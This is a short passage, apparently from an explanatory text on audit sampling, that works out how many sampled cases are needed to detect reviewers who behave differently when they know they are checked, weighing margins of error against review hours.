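Even a large difference in behaviour would produce only that two-point gap in final decisions. With 500 sampled cases, the gap's margin of error is also about two points, so the check could easily miss it. With 2,000, the margin falls to about one point. An organisation that suspects its reviewers behave differently when sampled may therefore need the 20% sample, which takes 41 hours, even if the smaller sample is precise enough to estimate the switch fraction.
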